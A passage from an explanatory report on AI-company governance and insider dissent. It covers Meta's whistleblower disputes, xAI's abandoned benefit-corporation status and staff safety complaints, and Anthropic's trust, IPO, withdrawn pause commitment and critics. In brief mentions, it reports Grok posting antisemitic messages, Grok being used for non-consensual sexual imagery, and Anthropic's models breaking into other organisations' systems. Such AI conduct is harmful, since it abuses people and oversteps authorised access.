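Meta's stronger argument is that it paid Wynn-Williams for her promise and she accepted the money. OpenAI, by contrast, had threatened to cancel equity that its employees had already earned. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that Meta raised the payment in August 2026, when Wynn-Williams asked the judge to throw out the order. She was still bound by the order in early December, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark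 Secrets*. Meta has defended its exit terms for more than a year and a half, while OpenAI gave up its own within days of bad publicity.

### Baig's retaliation claim

Attaullah Baig says he was WhatsApp's head of security from 2021 until Meta dismissed him in February 2025. He complained about ordinary cybersecurity, saying that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that attackers were hijacking 100,000 accounts a day. He wrote to Zuckerberg in January 2024 and complained to the SEC that November. Meta told SecurityWeek that he had been a software engineering manager, not the security chief, and said it dismissed him for poor performance.

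Baig sued in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of securities rules. A judge dismissed the claim in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) says his allegations were not enough to show that he had reported securities fraud, wire fraud or breaches of SEC disclosure rules. The judge left him free to try again and did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure.

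Haugen and Baig both went to the SEC. The investors who used Haugen's documents were suing over their own losses, but Baig was suing over his job. He therefore had to show that his warnings were of a kind the law protects, and being right about a serious danger is not enough to meet that test.

### Which Meta complaints concern AI

Some former Meta employees say the company used AI to choose people for layoffs and that the AI disproportionately picked disabled workers. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that the judge did not think they were likely to win on the evidence so far. This is an employment dispute, and nobody in it accuses Meta of building dangerous models.

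| Case | Does it concern AI? | Legal ground | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, 2021 | Partly: ranking and content moderation | Statements to investors; later consumer protection | Investors' suit survived in part; the states settled for up to $17 billion |
| Child-safety researchers, 2025 | Mostly not: headsets and social apps | Consumer protection and COPPA; employment law for the dismissals | New Mexico won $375 million; two researchers lost their jobs |
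| Wynn-Williams, 2025 | Mostly not | Contract and arbitration law | Gag order still in force |
| Baig, 2025 | No | Protection for securities whistleblowers | Dismissed in March 2026, with leave to try again |
| Layoffs, 2026 | Yes | Employment discrimination | Judge sceptical of an early order |

Officials could act on the claims about Meta's products because the company had described those products to investors and families, and existing law barred it from misleading either group. These laws apply less readily to fears about future AI. A laboratory that openly warns its technology might be catastrophic has not obviously misled anyone about that risk, although it could still mislead people about its safeguards.

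The states that used the insiders' evidence won money and new rules, but the insiders fared worse. DeFriez and Sevedge lost their jobs, and Wynn-Williams still cannot promote her book.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

xAI was formed in Nevada on March 9, 2023, as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", according to The Decoder. Nevada also required an outside assessment and a public report every year, which is stricter than Delaware's default.

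The enforcement rules were weak. Under Nevada's law, as published in Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022), only the corporation itself, or someone suing on its behalf in a derivative suit, can sue over a failure to pursue the public benefit. Shareholders usually bring derivative suits, so the most likely plaintiff would have been an investor in Musk's company, who had presumably invested to make money and may have had little reason to sue over the public benefit. Employees and Grok's users had no claim of their own under this law.

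xAI gave up the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reported the change in 2025, after it came to light in state records. In the meantime, people went on describing xAI as a benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) did so in May 2025, a year after the change. OpenAI had done the same that April, when it defended its own restructuring by pointing to Musk's company, so half of that comparison was already out of date.

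No insider seems to have objected publicly when xAI dropped the status, and many employees may not have known about the change. xAI also had no parent charity, so there were no charity directors, or attorney general supervising them, who might have stepped in. OpenAI, which had a nonprofit parent, spent about a year negotiating with two attorneys general over its restructuring.

The timing looks bad for Musk, who had sued OpenAI three months earlier for abandoning its public purpose. His defence would be that nobody had donated to xAI as a charity, and that he objected to turning a charity into a business, not to for-profit AI companies in general. That distinction is fair in law, but at the 2026 trial he also said that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial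 Commitment to OpenAI*.

### What former xAI staff say about safety

Complaints about xAI's safety work became prominent in 2025. That July, the company released its Grok 4 model without publishing safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Earlier that month, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler".

Devin Kim, one of xAI's earliest employees, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. He worked on post-training, the stage where developers shape how a model behaves. According to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), he warned that Grok could spread discrimination or information about weapons. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders.

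Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. Barrientos reports in *AI Safety Engineer Claims xAI Fired Him for Raising Grok Concerns* that Kim blames Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety, for ignoring safety directives. No court has tested Kim's account. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk. That job gives him a professional interest in the subject, but it also suggests that his concern is sincere.

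He claims wrongful dismissal, so he doesn't have to prove that xAI betrayed a public purpose. California's SB 53, which protects staff who report catastrophic risks, took effect a few months after he lost his job, so it probably came too late to help him.

More people left xAI in early 2026, and by February six of its twelve founders had gone, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them, Ba, thanked Musk and said he would stay close to the team. Two other former employees criticized the company anonymously to The Verge. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. People had already used Grok to produce sexual images of women and children without consent, which made the accusation easier to believe.

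"Zero safety" is probably an exaggeration. Norman Mu, who led a safety team at xAI and left that month, said in his farewell that the team had produced the company's first risk management framework and first model cards. But the two anonymous accounts and Kim's agree on the main point, that the company's leaders gave safety little weight.

Musk answered that some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He also said that safety was everyone's job at xAI. If nobody in particular is responsible for safety, it's hard to see who would delay a release, though some companies do work this way and a separate safety team can be easy to ignore.

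### Whether the benefit status could have helped

xAI is not a clean test of what a public-benefit purpose can do. The status lasted about fourteen months, and the main complaints from staff concern 2025 and 2026, when it had already gone. Perhaps an investor would eventually have used it.

Still, benefit corporation status probably would not have changed much for Kim. If xAI had held that status when it fired him, Nevada law would have given him no right, as an employee, to enforce the company's purpose. He would have needed a shareholder willing to enforce it, and he would probably have sued over his dismissal anyway. The yearly report might have given critics something to quote, but xAI's owners could have ended the duty to publish it by dropping the status.

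A stock market listing may give xAI's insiders more legal options than the company's benefit status did. SpaceX was days away from its listing when Kim sued. Once a company is listed, its employees can report misleading statements about safety to the SEC, as Haugen did, and shareholders can sue over them. xAI's employees would have to connect their warnings to what SpaceX had told investors, which Baig failed to do in his case against Meta.

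## Anthropic: a safety mission without a controlling charity

xAI dropped its public-benefit status after about fourteen months. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, has kept its own. Its founders broke away from OpenAI and set the company up in 2021, Global News reported, pledging to put more weight on safety. Anthropic therefore has an explicit safety mission, as OpenAI does, but no charity has ever controlled it. If a safety mission is enough to explain the accusations of betrayal at OpenAI, Anthropic's insiders should have made similar ones.

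Anthropic is a Delaware PBC whose certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders believed from the start that safety and profit went together. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the company's governance, says the founders thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. OpenAI's Charter makes a similar point about staying at the cutting edge, but OpenAI had also promised to cap its investors' profits and to stop competing with a careful rival. Anthropic made no such promises, and people who complain that it sells powerful models are mostly objecting to its original plan.

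### A trust in place of a charity

PBC status lets directors consider the public's interests, but it doesn't make them answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating a separate body in 2023. The Trust's five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that mainly lets them elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic chose the first trustees, including Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

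The Trust can now fill four of the seven board seats, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If the managers were about to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, the trustees couldn't stop the release themselves, because they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They would have to replace directors until a majority was willing to overrule the managers. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can order a halt directly.

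The Trust has not always used its power to elect directors. A director it had elected resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so for about five months the Trust's directors could not outvote the others.

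Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 gave the founders more power. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for investors, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Employees receive shares with votes on a few limited questions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in November 2023 and had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's staff might be more cautious than ordinary shareholders, but many of them also own stock.

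Outsiders have had trouble judging how strong the Trust is. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal report, said in October that Anthropic had not disclosed the Trust's terms. OpenAI's agreement with California, by contrast, is public.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's closest equivalent to the stop-and-assist clause was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy made "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people build biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous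 AI development*.

Anthropic's promise to pause if it failed to meet its safety standards was more specific than most of OpenAI's Charter, and Anthropic could tell whether the promise applied without comparing itself with a rival. But the promise also covered Anthropic's most advanced future models, and the company had left the safeguards for those largely undefined.

On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that no longer commits it to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons:

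- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had left the real risk uncertain.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft to be "currently not possible".

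Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

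The argument works if the rivals are less careful and would not slow down too. Suppose three laboratories are level and only one has good safeguards. If it stops for a year, the other two build the dangerous models anyway. But all three can believe that they are the careful one, and then none of them stops. OpenAI worried about the same race in 2018 and responded by promising to stand aside in some circumstances. There is also some evidence that one company's promises can influence its competitors. Anthropic itself says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one.

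Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. It also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other developers are taking the same precautions.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it broke its word when it withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it wrote that the situation it feared, a careful company pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. By that account, it withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. It also explained the change publicly, which OpenAI has not done for the stop-and-assist clause. But a promise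 to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected that pausing would.

### What staff said in public

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned the same month. In his farewell letter, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not accuse the company of breaking a particular promise. He was also worried about bioterrorism and other crises. He was proud of his work at Anthropic and planned to study poetry.

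Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was much more direct when he announced his resignation on September 7. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing* reports that he left about two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he probably did not resign for money.

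Two current employees then agreed with parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

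These statements from a company's own safety leads are alarming, but they are not accusations of betrayal. Anthropic has said much the same about the danger, and Hubinger also said the company was trying its best. Coxon complained that Anthropic's strategy was reckless. Leike, by contrast, had said that OpenAI's leaders had let safety slip behind products.

In response to Coxon, a company spokesperson said that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also pointed to its scaling policy, which the newspaper described as setting out when to slow development. That description is generous, because Anthropic had removed the unilateral pause from the policy seven months earlier.

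### Exit terms

Agreements that staff signed when leaving may partly explain why there were few earlier complaints. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, reports that Anthropic's severance agreements contained non-disparagement clauses that former staff had to keep secret. It says Anthropic backed off only after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. A co-founder suggested that the agreements had been ambiguous, but former employees replied that the ban was explicit.

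Anthropic's departing staff were probably under less pressure to sign than OpenAI's, because severance is usually paid on top of what an employee has already earned. But while the clauses lasted, they made a former employee's silence just as hard to interpret. By 2026 Sharma and Coxon could criticise the company openly.

### The statement of November 18, 2026

The harshest accusation came from an outside group, the Center for AI Safety, whose president is the former xAI engineer Devin Kim. It published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They wrote that it warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public.

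*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an unusual coalition that included safety researchers, AI ethicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. None of the roughly 90 signatories on the early list gave a past or present job at Anthropic, but they wrote their own descriptions, so a former employee could appear under another title.

A few signatories had worked at other laboratories. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI researcher, had joined both the 2025 amicus brief and the letter to the attorneys general. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation. Lawrence Lessig, who filed the former OpenAI employees' brief, also signed.

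The Center made three charges, and the evidence for them varies. The first was that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the investor filing supports this, since he found that self-improvement was central to the business plan and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. The second charge, that Anthropic weakened its pause commitments, is also true, though the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is hard to reconcile with the long public explanation in February. The third was that Anthropic had tried to weaken safety bills. The signatories made a different complaint about lobbying, accusing Anthropic of seeking self-serving regulation. Either accusation would need evidence about particular bills.

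Anthropic's main defence is the argument it made in February that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would build the technology first. This answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and still think it should build it. It answers the charge about branding less well. If Anthropic will not pause unless its competitors take similar precautions, customers and investors should know that its safety policy depends partly on what those competitors do.

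### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Anthropic employees had already joined staff at other AI companies in a much larger appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, and more than 1,300 by September, Nolan reported.

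The table compares it with an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The counts for that statement come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

| Company | Current staff who signed the October 2025 statement | Signatories of the July 2026 letter on the first day |
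|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google (only Google DeepMind in 2025) | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | None | 62 |
| xAI | None | Not among the four largest groups |

Anthropic accounted for 47% of the July signatories, though Google is a far larger company. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed the 2025 statement. Signing was therefore much safer in July, because an employee who signs alongside the chief executive is not accusing that executive of anything. Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names.

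The signatories did not need to show that any company had broken its charter, so an engineer at Meta, which has no safety mission, could sign on the same terms as one at Anthropic. The letter also fits Anthropic's argument that no company can safely slow down alone. Mowshowitz found the same position in Anthropic's investor filing, where the company treated most forms of pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together. That may well be right, but it also lets the company support a slowdown while continuing to race until governments act.

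### Who could enforce Anthropic's promises

The trustees have the most direct power, because they can replace a majority of the board. According to Morley and his colleagues, if the trustees fail to use that power, Anthropic can sue to enforce the Trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's purpose includes benefiting humanity, but neither the public nor employees acting as employees can sue over it. Because the Trust is not a charity, the attorneys general do not supervise it as they do the OpenAI Foundation.

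The stock market listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over the PBC's balancing duty. Before, they needed to own 2% of the company, which would be $40 billion of stock at the $2 trillion valuation that Nolan reported Anthropic might approach. Now they need only $2 million of stock. Some employees probably own that much, so they could sue as shareholders, which OpenAI's staff could never do over the Charter. They would still find it hard to win, because the duty gives directors so much discretion.

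Investors could also sue if Anthropic misled them about its safeguards, as Meta's investors have done over child safety and hate speech. But Anthropic has openly said that it will not promise to pause alone, so that decision is unlikely to be the basis of a case.

Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. The company could drop its best-known safety commitment without asking any public official. Its list of policy versions shows three more revisions between April 2 and May 26, 2026. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps a separate document for its obligations under laws such as California's SB 53.

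### Why Anthropic drew fewer accusations

Nolan wrote in September that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes", and that departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI. This suggests that an explicit mission is not enough to attract accusations of betrayal. Anthropic's mission was at least as prominent as OpenAI's, and it had hired many people who were worried about catastrophe, including Todor Markov and others from OpenAI.

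This is partly because Anthropic had promised less. Its staff joined a company that was openly trying to build leading models and make money from them, and it had no charitable structure or profit cap to abandon. Its founders also stayed together, and no one has reported that it broke a promise to a safety team, as OpenAI reportedly did over compute. The old non-disparagement clauses may have hidden some discontent, but probably not enough to explain the whole difference.

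Criticism grew in 2026, after Anthropic withdrew its most specific promise. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* says the site had spent most of the year tracking the gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. The withdrawn promise was only one of several reasons for criticism, since Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

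The November statement is the best evidence that a safety mission attracts criticism. Its signatories acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were racing too, and said they had singled Anthropic out because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". But they were outsiders responding to its public image. The insiders who criticised Anthropic mostly accepted that its leaders believed in the mission, and Coxon thought this belief kept them racing.
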